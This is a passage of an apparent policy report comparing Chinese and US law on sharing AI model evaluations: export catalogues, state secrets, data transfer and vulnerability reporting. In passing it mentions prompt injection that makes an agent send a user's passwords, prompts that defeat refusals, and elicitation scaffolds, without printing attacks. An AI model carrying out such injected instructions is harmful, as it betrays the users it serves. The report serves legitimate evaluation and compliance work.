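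Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export. The developer can get an automatic licence if it uses its own overseas cloud or the risk is similarly manageable. An evaluator who wants a full copy of a closed model for a laboratory in California would need an ordinary licence, which is harder to get. The evaluator can therefore send prompts to a restricted model and read its answers, but cannot easily inspect its weights or retrain it to look for capabilities hidden by its refusals.

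China's draft therefore does not restrict what the Commerce Department restricted in its June order to Anthropic. On this point, MOFCOM gives evaluators who depend on remote access more certainty than BIS does.

The spokesperson described the exemption as applying to restricted models, so it is unclear whether a company could offer foreigners a model trained on core data, because exporting that model would be prohibited. The spokesperson also spoke of large-model technology and did not mention tools for finding vulnerabilities. The general test is whether technology leaves China, which suggests that foreigners may also use such tools through a website, but a Chinese company would be wise to ask MOFCOM before relying on that.

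### Published technology and the act of publishing it

Announcement No. 48 excludes technology that has already entered the public domain "through open-sourcing, publishing academic papers and other means". An open benchmark or the method section of a published paper can therefore be exported freely, even if it describes a listed technology. Like the American exclusion, this one leaves room for channels it does not name. Publishing part of a technology presumably exempts only that part, so a developer that has released a model's weights may still need a licence to explain how it trained the model.

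The two countries treat first publication differently. In China, unlike under the EAR, open-sourcing a restricted AI technology is itself an export, so the developer needs an automatic licence. MOFCOM promises to grant it almost immediately (its phrase means roughly "declare it and it can go"). China's position is therefore closer to the cautious reading of the ITAR, though its procedure is much quicker.

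Academic drafts could be a problem, because China exempts only technology that is already public and has no equivalent of the EAR's rule for manuscripts. MOFCOM lists automatic licences for open-sourcing, joint research using overseas resources, work on international standards, and some overseas computing and chip manufacturing, but not for submitting papers. A Chinese researcher who wants to send a foreign journal an unpublished technique for finding vulnerabilities with AI may need a licence first, much as the Dutch government required Ron Fouchier's team to get one. Posting the paper openly under an automatic licence before submitting it might avoid this problem.

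The draft also has no fundamental-research exclusion. A Chinese team that wants to discuss a restricted technology with foreign colleagues before publication would have to do so as part of joint research and obtain the automatic licence. This will not matter for most evaluation work, because the researchers will not be discussing anything on the list.

### The registration duty

The registration requirement lasts from 16 October 2026 until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies to every technology in the annex, including those the ministries intend to prohibit, and to exports begun but not finished by that date. CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) cites Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as the legal basis. It says the purpose is to learn what companies want to export and to guard against risks in the meantime.

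An exporter must register on MOFCOM's online platform before any of the following:

1. transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for example by assigning a patent
2. licensing technology in China for use abroad
3. letting a foreign party become the owner or actual controller of technology in China
4. any other transfer for which MOFCOM has expressly required registration, by notice or otherwise.

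The form covers the identities of the two parties, the technology's destination and purpose, and the export's value. The announcement contains no requirement that MOFCOM approve the registration and no penalty for failing to register.

The duty already affects open-source developers. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered within a week, then released models openly and licensed them overseas. An open-source licence permits use abroad, so the second trigger seems to apply.

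The second trigger is the most likely to apply to evaluators. A Chinese institute that lets a London laboratory use its test software has licensed technology for use abroad, and it should register if the software contains anything in the annex. Describing a method in a seminar is not a transfer of ownership or a licence in the ordinary sense. The last trigger gives MOFCOM a power similar to the "is informed" letter, so a foreign partner should ask the Chinese side whether MOFCOM has sent it such a notice.

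### MOFCOM's reasons and the criticism

MOFCOM's main argument is that the technology could be misused. Its spokesperson said that AI for generating malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that it could endanger other countries as well as China if non-state groups obtained it. The spokesperson also said that major economies already control such technologies and that the revision is routine and not directed at any country.

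The argument about misuse is persuasive for malicious code, and American rules on intrusion software rest on a similar concern. It explains much less about a top-ten ranking, which measures commercial and scientific strength at least as much as danger. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) places the draft in China's competition with Washington. Rong connects it to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta. Beijing ordered the sale undone in April 2026. On that account, the draft is partly a way to keep valuable technology Chinese. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who similarly say that timely updates prevent the outflow of core technologies.

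ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that critics fear the rules will hold back Chinese companies just as developers abroad are turning to their cheaper models. The two quick registrations are some evidence against this, but the reports of them come from a state-affiliated account and concern two of the country's most prominent AI companies. A small testing group may not be registered as quickly. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) notes that the restrictions would at least be more clearly defined. Two Beijing lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that companies now want to know whether clearer operating guidance will follow.

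The claim of even-handedness is mostly fair, since the draft has no list of disfavoured countries. However, MOFCOM promises easier exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for building capacity, sharing technology and writing rules together. An evaluator from a non-member country cannot count on the same treatment.

Yuyuan Tantian argues that judging risk need not be left to the few who can build leading models, because training one takes tens of thousands of chips while testing one for safety is far cheaper. This is a good argument for independent testing in many countries. But some of the best tests of a model's hacking ability use tools that find vulnerabilities automatically, and the draft would restrict the export of that technology.

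### Applying the draft to the six parts of an evaluation

None of the entries that the ministries or the press have described mentions test methods, scores or other results. The draft applies to evaluation knowledge when the material contains a listed technology, which is most likely with agents and cyber tools.

| Part | Likely position under the draft | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Written method | Outside | Instructions detailed enough to build a listed agent or attack tool |
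| Test software | Usually outside | Components that generate malicious code, find vulnerabilities or coordinate powerful agents |
| Question set | Usually outside | Answers that explain a listed technology |
| Transcripts | Usually outside | A record that reveals how a listed tool works |
| Scores | Outside | Nothing in the draft, though they may show that a model is controlled |
| Elicitation and safeguard findings | Depends on the technique | An agent system that itself passes the thresholds |

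An October 2026 evaluation shows where the line might fall. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, tested AI agents that look for software vulnerabilities. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026) reports that a system from the security company 360 was the first to pass. The test had 12 requirements covering target variety, task complexity, degree of automation and accuracy of findings. The institute could probably send the requirements and the result to a foreign colleague. But the system itself is AI-assisted vulnerability-finding technology, so 360 would currently have to register before licensing it abroad, and would need a licence once the restriction takes effect.

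Transcripts from such a test are harder to classify. A transcript that shows only the flaw an agent found reveals a result, but if it also shows how the agent chose where to look, which tools it combined and how it recovered from mistakes, an engineer might be able to rebuild part of the technique. MOFCOM says that the catalogue doesn't cover products made with a listed technology, and an evaluator could argue that a transcript is a product of the agent. That argument is untested, and the ministry was probably thinking of goods such as solar panels. The flaw itself raises a separate question under China's rules on reporting vulnerabilities.

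Elicitation is the part of ordinary evaluation work that the list is most likely to cover. Evaluators often improve a model's performance by building a scaffold, which is software that divides a task into steps, assigns them to several copies of the model and gives each copy tools. A good scaffold may meet the planning or tool-use criteria in entry 266505X even if the model it runs is open. A single prompt that gets round a model's refusals would not meet those criteria. A Chinese evaluator can therefore describe what a scaffold achieved and withhold the code, or open-source the scaffold and let the foreign colleague download it.

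Biological and chemical material needs to be checked against both the catalogue and China's dual-use list. The draft's biomedical additions to the catalogue include technology for pathogenic microorganisms, and the dual-use list has its own entries for biological and chemical items. MOFCOM offers automatic licences for restricted biomedical technology in public-health emergencies and in joint research using overseas resources, but these apply only to the catalogue's controls. If a protocol is also on the dual-use list, the Chinese evaluator needs a licence under the Export Control Law, even to show it to a foreign visitor in Beijing.

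## Checking China's state-secrets, data and vulnerability rules

Other Chinese rules can apply to a Chinese evaluator's transcript even when it contains no technology from the export catalogue. State-secrets law can cover what it reveals about a government project, data law can cover the records used in the test, and a 2021 regulation can cover any software flaw it describes. Much depends on who commissioned the work. A university team that tests public models with its own questions will seldom have a secrecy problem, but an institute that runs the same test for a ministry may need permission to share even the scores.

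### How a scientific matter becomes a state secret

The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter that concerns national security and interests, that officials have identified through legal procedures, and that only a limited number of people may know for a set time. This version of the law took effect on 1 May 2024, and JETRO's Japanese translation, updated in March 2026, lists no later revision.

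Science and technology is one of seven categories in the law, which does not explain which scientific matters qualify. Ross (2024), in *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, notes that the revision kept the original definition and its broad range of topics. The science ministry and the secrecy administration give more detail in their *科学技术保密规定* (2015), the rules on secrecy in science and technology. A scientific matter should be secret if a leak could have any of four effects:

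1. weakening national defence or public security
2. reducing the international competitiveness of China's science and technology
3. holding back long-term economic and social development
4. damaging the country's reputation, interests or foreign relations.

The second effect is the hardest for evaluators to judge. An elicitation technique that gives a Chinese model a clear lead over its rivals might qualify as a state secret, although it has nothing to do with weapons. However, the 2015 rules forbid classifying anything already public in China or abroad, anything whose spread nobody can effectively control, and anything that is neither internationally competitive nor related to defence or public security. A test method that a Chinese team took from a published English paper is therefore not a state secret.

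The State Secrets Law has three levels. The table combines it with the 2015 rules on giving scientific secrets to foreigners.

| Level | Harm if leaked | Usual maximum period | Who can classify | Who approves giving it to foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 绝密 | Especially serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies, and units they authorise | The science ministry, after the responsible central ministry agrees; not allowed in principle |
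| 机密 | Serious | 20 years | The same, plus city-level bodies and units they authorise | The responsible central ministry |
| 秘密 | Some | 10 years | The same as for 机密 | The responsible central ministry or provincial department |

The Chinese names for the secrecy levels are safer to use than the English ones because translations differ. The translation of the law uses "top secret", "secret" and "confidential" for the three levels, but a Ministry of Science and Technology standard for marking research reports translates the middle level as "classified". An American who sees "confidential" on a translated cover page can check the level against the original characters.

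Within each organisation, a staff member proposes a classification, and the head or someone the head designates approves it. They work from official lists of secret matters, which the national secrecy administration draws up for each field, alone or with the relevant ministry. Under the administration's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), in force since May 2025, the contents of these lists can themselves be secret. A foreign partner or a Chinese researcher without clearance may therefore be unable to check whether a subject is listed.

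The State Council's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), which implements the law, also requires an organisation to classify anything that summarises, combines or elaborates on an existing secret. If an institute tests a model for a classified defence project, a summary of the scores is probably secret too. A general grading script written for the same project might not be, because under the 2025 classification rules, work that does not summarise, combine or elaborate on a secret should not inherit its classification.

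### Unclear cases and combined data

If a matter seems to meet the legal test for a state secret but is not on any list, the implementing regulations require the organisation to propose a classification level, protect the material at that level and report it to the national or provincial secrecy administration within 10 working days. The administration then has another 10 working days to decide. An unclear case can therefore delay an exchange for about a month, even if the material turns out not to be secret. If two organisations disagree about an existing classification, both must use the highest level that either has proposed until the dispute is resolved.

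These procedures are for state bodies and for organisations that handle state secrets. The 2015 rules let others, including individuals with a finished scientific result, ask the authorities to classify their material. None of these rules expressly lets a private AI company get a decision that its material is free to share. If investigators later suspect a leak, they can ask the secrecy administration whether the material was secret, so a researcher may get the first official answer during an investigation. The administration has 30 days to answer, with a possible extension of another 30.

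Records that are harmless separately can become a state secret when combined. The 2025 classification rules cover combined data that reach "a certain precision or scale". If no list covers the combined data but they meet the law's general test, the organisation must protect them and report them to the central ministry for that field. One transcript showing that a power company's chatbot can be fooled is unlikely to qualify, but a database of such failures across the whole electricity industry might. The State Department took a related position on aggregated ITAR data in 2013, so evaluators in both countries should classify a collection separately from the files in it.

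### Work secrets

A work secret is information that a state body or secrecy-related organisation produces or obtains while carrying out its functions, and that is not a state secret but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. Article 64 of the State Secrets Law requires protective measures for work secrets and leaves the details to separate rules. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* notes that the law does not clearly define the term. The implementing regulations of September 2024 require central government bodies to list the work secrets in their own fields and file the lists with the secrecy administration, but do not require them to publish the lists.

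This category matters most to institutes that test models for ministries. Suppose the industry ministry asks a state institute to test ten chatbots before it decides how to regulate them. The scores might reveal no technology, but releasing them could embarrass a developer or show which way the ministry is leaning. Either could count as an adverse effect. This reasoning would not apply to the institute's own public benchmark, even if it used the same questions.

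Lawyers disagree mildly about how much the 2024 revision changed. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* (2024) describes most of the amendments as updates for new technology and newer legislation. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* (2024) also says they mainly affect government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets, but advises multinational companies that deal with those bodies to consider the law too. The implementing regulations support the narrower reading. They provide for disciplinary action against responsible staff when a leak of work secrets is serious, but contain no specific penalty for a foreign recipient. A foreign evaluator still has a reason to care about the risk, because the Chinese colleague bears it.

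The rules name the officials who can approve sending state secrets abroad, but neither the law nor its implementing regulations say who can approve this for work secrets. The Chinese institute's best course is to ask the ministry that commissioned the test for written permission that names the files and the recipient.

### Review before publication or exchange

State bodies and organisations that handle state secrets must review information before releasing it. The implementing regulations require item-by-item review, so approval of a paper does not necessarily cover the dataset attached to it. Under the 2015 rules, staff with access to scientific secrets must also go through a secrecy review before publishing a paper, applying for a patent or taking part in an academic exchange, and must tell their institution before joining any foreign scientific exchange. An organisation running a classified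 project must review the project's papers and exchanges in advance, and normally may not hire foreigners for it.

Open lectures, study visits and joint research must not involve scientific secrets. If an exchange requires sharing one, the Chinese side must obtain the approval shown in the table and sign a confidentiality agreement with the foreign party. That agreement would probably disqualify any resulting American work from the fundamental-research exclusion.

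A private Chinese company that handles no state secrets is exempt from the item-by-item review rule, although everyone in China must keep state secrets. Many useful partners are at universities and state institutes that do handle state secrets, and a foreign co-author should expect these partners to need time for review. It is sensible to send them the final paper, appendices and slides together, since an appendix added later may need a new review.

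Unclassified reports can also have limited circulation. The science ministry's standard has a "restricted" level (限制级) between open reports and state secrets, for reports that contain technical know-how or sensitive information. A Chinese partner who says a report is "not secret" may still be unable to send it.

The State Council's General Office issued separate measures on scientific data in 2018. They apply mainly to data from government-funded research, which could include question sets and transcripts. If a foreign journal requires authors to submit such data, they must first give the data to their own institution. Giving data that involve state secrets to a foreign partner requires approval and a confidentiality agreement. Data that involve national security, trade secrets or personal privacy should not be shared by default. If sharing is necessary, the institution must first examine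 the purpose and the recipient.

### Important data and core data

The Data Security Law of 2021 applies to private companies as well as state bodies, whether or not a document has been classified. Core data are data that concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. Important data are a wider class with less strict rules. The State Council's *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024), regulations on network data in force since 1 January 2025, define important data as data from particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused.

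Anyone who wants to send important data abroad must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. But the CAC's March 2024 provisions on cross-border data narrowed this duty, and the 2025 regulations kept the change. A sender now has to apply for an important-data assessment only if the relevant department or region has told it that the data is important or has published a notice saying so. The 2024 provisions also exempt data produced in international academic cooperation from the transfer procedures if it contains no important data or personal information.

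The data rules will therefore normally allow a question set that evaluators wrote themselves to leave China. The set may need closer review if it contains real material, such as patients' genetic sequences, detailed maps or the layout of an electricity network. Evaluators can often solve this problem by replacing the real material with invented examples that test the same skill.

Whether a transcript is covered depends largely on what the testers put into the model. If they pasted in a hospital's internal records to test how well the model analyses them, the transcript contains those records. Conversations with ordinary users may contain personal information, which falls under a separate law. The 2024 provisions exempt most organisations from that law's transfer procedures if they send abroad data on fewer than 100,000 people in a year and none of it is sensitive. The sender must still meet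 the law's other duties, including notice and consent, so removing names and contact details is simpler than relying on the exemption.

Red-team records are the most likely of the three to count as important data. A list of prompts that defeat a general chatbot's refusals probably does not directly endanger the economy, but a record showing how to make a bank's or power company's AI agent carry out false instructions could, particularly if it names the systems involved. A foreign partner should assume that core data cannot be transferred.

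Organisations that handle important data have had to assess the risks every year since 20 August 2026, according to a Huanqiu report (2026) on measures that the CAC issued with two ministries. The measures encourage organisations that handle only general data to do so at least once every three years. A foreign evaluator can ask whether the partner's latest assessment covered the evaluation records. But the CAC's notice rule does not protect against secrecy law, because material can be a state secret even if no department has listed it as important data.

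### Reporting a software vulnerability

In a hacking evaluation, a model may find a flaw in a real product. China has regulated such discoveries since 1 September 2021, when provisions on vulnerabilities in network products, issued by the industry ministry, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, took effect. Duan and Xie (2021) explain in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* that the provisions cover hardware and software and give different duties to companies that supply products, companies that run networks, and people who look for flaws.

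A product's supplier must report a flaw to the industry ministry's platform within two days of learning about it. According to SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, the report must include the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics, harm and reach. The platform passes the information to two other national cybersecurity bodies. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes the two-day rule as current law that also covers network operators, although Duan and Xie's table lists it only for suppliers. A company that offers its own chatbot is usually both a supplier and a network operator, so the difference seldom matters to an AI developer.

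The provisions encourage outside researchers to report flaws to the authorities but do not set them a two-day deadline. They do restrict what researchers may do with a flaw:

- They may not normally publish it before the supplier has fixed it.
- When they publish it, they must publish a remedy or preventive measure at the same time.
- They may not publish or supply tools made specifically for exploiting flaws in ways that endanger network security.
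- They may not give undisclosed details to "overseas organizations or individuals other than network product providers", in the translation that The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* gives.

Suppose an agent in Beijing finds an unknown flaw in an American company's database program. The Chinese team may tell the company about the flaw, but it is not allowed to send the agent's transcript to an American evaluation institute that wants to know how capable the agent is, at least until the flaw is public. The team could report that the agent found one serious flaw in a widely used program, as long as it gave no details that would help anyone locate the flaw. The EAR's exemption for vulnerability disclosure leads to a similar result.

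When an American reports a flaw to a Chinese supplier, the supplier must pass it to the government within two days, often before a fix exists. The timing of the report therefore matters if the same flaw affects other products. If the flaw is in a shared component, telling the component's developer first gives its other users a better chance of getting a fix before details spread.

The fines are small by American standards. According to Duan and Xie, a research organisation that refuses to correct a breach, or whose breach has serious consequences, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the people responsible face fines of 5,000 to 50,000 yuan. Most institutes would worry more that the authorities can also close their website or revoke their business licence.

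### Whether a weakness in a model is a product vulnerability

The 2021 provisions predate ChatGPT and were probably written with ordinary networks and devices in mind. When the industry ministry opened its reporting sites, the South China Morning Post's *Beijing launches websites reporting cybersecurity vulnerabilities* described them as covering networks, apps, industrial control systems and smart cars. A chatbot is software, or at least part of a software product, so its supplier is probably covered. A bad answer from the chatbot is less clearly a "vulnerability".

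Technical usage supports a distinction between failures of AI models and security flaws in the underlying software. *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the security company 360, places jailbreaks, adversarial attacks and backdoors under content safety and treats security flaws in the underlying software separately. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that failures such as adversarial prompts look like vulnerabilities but do not fit the definition in the international catalogue of software flaws. NVIDIA sells AI products and benefits from a narrow definition, but the Chinese researchers make much the same distinction.

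Chinese usage is inconsistent, though. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an "infinite output" vulnerability that Peking University researchers found in DeepSeek's R1 model, in which a particular prompt keeps the model writing endlessly. That resembles an ordinary attack that overloads a server. Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) reports that a national database recorded a surge of AI-related flaws over ten days in March, and that Beijing was especially worried about OpenClaw, an AI agent program. Flaws in an agent program can be ordinary software flaws, so this bulletin does not show that officials would treat a jailbreak the same way.

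| Finding | Likely position under the 2021 provisions |
|---|---|
| The model discovers a flaw in another company's router | Covered |
| The software that runs the model lets an outsider read other users' files | Covered |
| A web page makes an AI agent send its user's passwords to a stranger | Probably covered, as a flaw in the agent product |
| A prompt makes the model write without end and overloads the service | Doubtful |
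| A prompt gets the model to answer questions it should refuse | Probably not covered |
| The model scores highly on a test of biological knowledge | Not covered |

In doubtful cases, the Chinese team can report the problem to the developer first, then share details abroad after the developer has fixed and disclosed it. This delays sharing but avoids the question of whether the team may share earlier. If the foreign partner developed the affected model, the exception for suppliers should allow the team to tell the partner directly.

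### The Counter-Espionage Law

China's revised Counter-Espionage Law (*中华人民共和国反间谍法*, 2023) could cover material that none of the other rules would restrict. Its definition of espionage covers stealing, prying into, buying or illegally providing state secrets, intelligence and "other documents, data, materials or items" that concern national security and interests. This part of the definition expressly includes foreign institutions, organisations and individuals other than spy agencies.

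An evaluator therefore cannot rely on the absence of a secrecy mark. If a foreign researcher quietly pays an employee of a state laboratory for its held-out question set, the lack of a stamp on the file would be a weak defence. The conduct must still be one of the listed acts, and receiving a report that an institute reviewed and chose to send is hard to describe as stealing or prying. A dated approval from the institution protects both the sender and the recipient. Sending requests through the institution and explaining their purpose also helps, because repeated private questions to one employee about unpublished tests could look like prying.

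### Travel limits on AI staff

Chinese law restricts foreign travel by people with access to state secrets. Under the State Secrets Law, they need approval to leave the country, and officials must refuse it if they believe the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. The law also limits their travel and employment for a period after they leave a secret post. The implementing regulations require the employer's personnel and secrecy offices to give their views on each trip, and they also require training beforehand and reports from abroad. The Counter-Espionage Law lets the state security authorities bar a citizen from leaving the country for a period on similar grounds, whether or not that person has clearance.

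The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek had restricted travel by some employees, and that some of them had handed over their passports. These reports describe instructions to particular people and companies, and do not establish a general legal ban on travel by AI researchers. The constraints may still be real, since an employee whose company keeps their passport cannot attend a meeting abroad, even if the published law allows it.

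A host should ask an invited researcher early whether the trip needs approval, and should not press for the reason if the trip is cancelled. Approval to travel does not cover sharing material, so a researcher whose employer has approved a conference visit still needs a review of the slides.

### What Chinese institutions publish about AI risks

Published work gives some idea of what passes review. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it describes as its counterpart to the British and US AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says China has begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI and the need for international coordination.

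The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) has released unflattering results about Chinese models. According to ChinAI's summary of a CAICT report, a joint test with Ant Group found sensitive categories of content in 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes. CAICT also reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, which it did not name, rose 200% under attacks that tried to induce it.

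Test designs are public too. BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* describes a planned state-led benchmark with six dimensions, including robustness and privacy, and 31 specific risks in five categories. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in a Chinese engineering journal, analyses real security incidents involving large language models and rates the main types of risk as high, medium or low.

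These examples suggest that Chinese institutions can openly publish methods, risk categories and summary scores, even when the scores reflect badly on a well-known Chinese company. They are much weaker evidence about whether institutions can publish full transcripts of dangerous answers or tests of models for government use, because none of the examples include either. Outsiders also cannot count the papers that reviewers blocked. A foreign evaluator who wants a quick exchange can start with the types of material that Chinese institutions already publish, and cite a published example when asking a cautious partner for something similar.

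### Whether Chinese rules are vaguer than American ones

People often say that Chinese security law is deliberately vague, while American export law is complicated but can be looked up. This is largely true for secrecy rules. An American can read the whole Commerce Control List and ask BIS to classify an item, but a foreign evaluator may be unable to see the Chinese lists of state secrets or work secrets. The Counter-Espionage Law also refers to other material concerning national interests, which no list defines. An evaluator who guesses wrong about what these rules cover can face a criminal investigation.

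Some of China's rules are clear, and some are clearer than their American equivalents. The two-day reporting deadline and the ban on sharing undisclosed flaws abroad are plain, though their application to chatbots is not. Under the CAC's rule, data need not be assessed as important data unless they have been listed as such. That gives a sender a clearer answer than an American gets when deciding whether a transcript contains technology "required" for producing a toxin. MOFCOM has said that remote use of a restricted model is not an export, while BIS's treatment of the same question remained in dispute after its June order to Anthropic.

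American law also has hidden rules. "Is informed" letters are confidential, and the one to Anthropic changed the law for two models within hours. The agencies have not explained, in published regulations or elsewhere, when a model's answer is controlled, whether good-faith red-teaming can count as helping a weapons programme, or whether a developer that lends a model is a research sponsor.

The larger difference is that an evaluator can do more to resolve the uncertainty in the United States than in China. A company in the United States can request a classification, apply for a licence and sometimes sue, although the lawsuit over the Anthropic order ended without a ruling. In China, the formal procedures for resolving doubts about secrecy are open mainly to state bodies and organisations that handle secrets. A foreign evaluator has to rely on its Chinese partner to use them, so a partner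 with a working secrecy office is more useful than one that promises to share files informally.

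## Choosing a lawful way to exchange evaluations, with a worked case

Once two evaluators have sorted their material under both countries' laws, they can publish it, work through a standards body, ask the US government for a ruling or a licence, go through their governments, or keep nearly everything at home and compare scores. For most partners, it makes sense to start by publishing the method and exchanging scores. The slower routes are worthwhile only for a particular file that this approach doesn't cover.

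### Publishing first, then discussing

Publishing is the simplest route under the EAR, but sharing an unpublished detail in later discussion is still a new release. Partners can reduce this risk by answering questions in public. If a colleague in Shanghai asks how the graders treated half-correct answers, the American partner can add the explanation to the paper or post it in the code repository's public forum, then send a link. This is slower than a private conversation, but each answer is already public when the colleague reads it.

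Publication is irreversible and ruins a held-out question set. Publishing dangerous material to avoid needing a licence is a bad idea, even where the EAR would allow it. The Chinese partner may also have to deal with MOFCOM before posting its own software.

### Running a shared method at home and exchanging scores

In this arrangement, the partners agree on a method, write their own questions, test models in their own countries and exchange only the scores. Neither side normally needs a licence, and neither has to reveal its questions or transcripts.

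The weakness is that neither side can check the other's figures. A partner could write easy questions or, in a test of dangerous skills, stop looking for better prompts once the score is reassuringly low. Also testing the same open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, helps because both sides can download it. If one side reports 70% for that model and the other 30%, they know before comparing other results that their questions or elicitation differ.

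Each side can also publish a hash of its question set before testing. A hash is a short string computed from a file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, but it changes if anyone alters them. This stops a partner from swapping in other questions later, though not from writing poor ones.

When scores differ widely, people ask why, and the reason may be an unpublished elicitation technique. The partners should therefore agree beforehand on what staff may explain freely, such as the number of attempts and the time limit, and on who will review any other answer.

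### Standards bodies and the Entity List

A standards body suits partners who want a common method that others will use too. Americans and Chinese already sit together on the main international committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. MOFCOM's draft offers automatic licences for work on international standards, and BIS has a special permission for such work. However, a standard often takes years to write, and it covers how to run a test, not what a particular test found.

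BIS created the permission because of confusion about the Entity List. Each entry on that list names an organisation, states which items need a licence (usually everything subject to the EAR) and gives BIS's policy for reviewing applications, which is often a presumption of denial. Licence exceptions are normally unavailable. The list can include research bodies as well as manufacturers, and in March 2025 BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which runs its own model-evaluation platform.

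In May 2019 BIS added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and dozens of its affiliates to the Entity List. Within two weeks the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional body that publishes journals and standards, told its editors not to use Huawei employees as peer reviewers. The IEEE feared that showing unpublished manuscripts to Huawei staff would expose its volunteers to legal risk. Huawei employees could still be members, submit papers and attend conferences.

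The reaction in China was angry. Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, resigned from IEEE editorial boards, and the China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with the IEEE's Communications Society. On 2 June the IEEE readmitted Huawei employees as reviewers and editors, explaining that the Commerce Department had clarified how the rules applied to publishing.

The regulations had not changed in the meantime. The EAR's exclusion for published information already covered manuscripts sent to reviewers, and the Entity List applies only to items subject to the EAR. A few days' pause was understandable given the penalties, but the IEEE could have asked Commerce before it announced a ban. The episode helps evaluators who want a listed institute's staff to review a paper, but not those who want to show the staff a question set that nobody intends to publish.

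Standards committees had a harder problem, because members often share material that never appears in the final standard. Some American companies held back from meetings that Huawei attended, which weakened their influence over the standards. In June 2020 BIS allowed Americans to release certain technology to Huawei without a licence when contributing to a standard. In September 2022 it extended the permission to cover software and all organisations on the Entity List.

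The 2022 version covered EAR99 material, items controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, and some cryptographic technology. Participants had to intend to publish the resulting standard. BIS revised its standards rules again in July 2024, so anyone relying on the permission should read the current text.

Under the 2022 terms, an American could show a listed Chinese institute EAR99 grading code while a committee drafted a public testing standard. The permission did not cover information on producing listed pathogens or a conversation after the meeting about the American's own unpublished results.

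### Asking BIS for an answer

An evaluator who cannot tell whether a file is controlled can ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion. Under BIS's *Part 748*, a classification identifies which control list entry, if any, describes an item. An advisory opinion covers other questions about the EAR, including whether a particular transfer needs a licence and whether BIS would be likely to grant one.

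A classification request must normally propose a classification and explain it in enough technical detail for BIS to check. Each request may cover up to six items, although BIS can accept more if they are closely related. It is unclear whether a file of 60 questions would count as one item or 60. An evaluator could submit six representative questions, or explain in the request why the whole set belongs together.

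A BIS classification does not decide whether an item is subject to the EAR, so it cannot confirm that the fundamental-research exclusion applies. That is a question for an advisory opinion. An opinion that a licence is unnecessary or likely to be granted does not bind BIS to issue one later, and neither a classification nor an opinion rules out control by another agency, such as the State Department.

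BIS's rules set a target of 14 days for classifications and 30 days for advisory opinions, but novel questions can take longer. Asking BIS makes most sense for material the evaluator will share repeatedly, such as a question set that several partners want. For a single transcript, removing the doubtful passage is usually quicker.

### Applying for a licence

A partner in China can ordinarily see unpublished answers that match a control list entry for pathogens only under a licence. Only a person in the United States may apply for a licence to export from there, so the partner in China cannot apply. The applicant must name all the parties, and BIS keeps applications confidential unless a senior Commerce official approves their release.

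Federal rules give the agencies 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, though time spent waiting for information may not count toward the 90 days. Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that a first licence takes a month or more. An application to send pathogen technology to China could well take longer, and BIS may refuse it.

A narrow request is most likely to be approved. An evaluator might ask to show two named researchers ten reference answers on a screen, and explain in the request why scores alone would not settle the question. A request to send a whole archive to an institute would worry officials more and be harder to justify. The applicant should expect conditions, such as a ban on passing the material on, and should check that the partner can accept them.

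The Chinese partner may also need a licence to reply, in which case the exchange has to wait for the slower government. For most exchanges, the answers would not be useful enough to justify the delay. The delay may be justified if two good tests give conflicting results on whether a model can help someone produce a pathogen, since the two sides cannot explain the conflict without looking at some of the answers.

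### Going through the two governments

An American evaluator can give a finding to CAISI and let officials decide what to tell China. Giving it to American officials in the United States is not an export. If a confidentiality agreement covers the finding, the evaluator may need the developer's consent before sharing it. Once CAISI has the finding, the evaluator loses control over what happens next.

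Licence Exception GOV, which might cover a British institute in a joint biodefence test, is unlikely to help with a Chinese partner. A Shanghai research institute is not a government agency merely because it receives state money. The exception's broader provision for "cooperating governments" does not include China's.

### The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel

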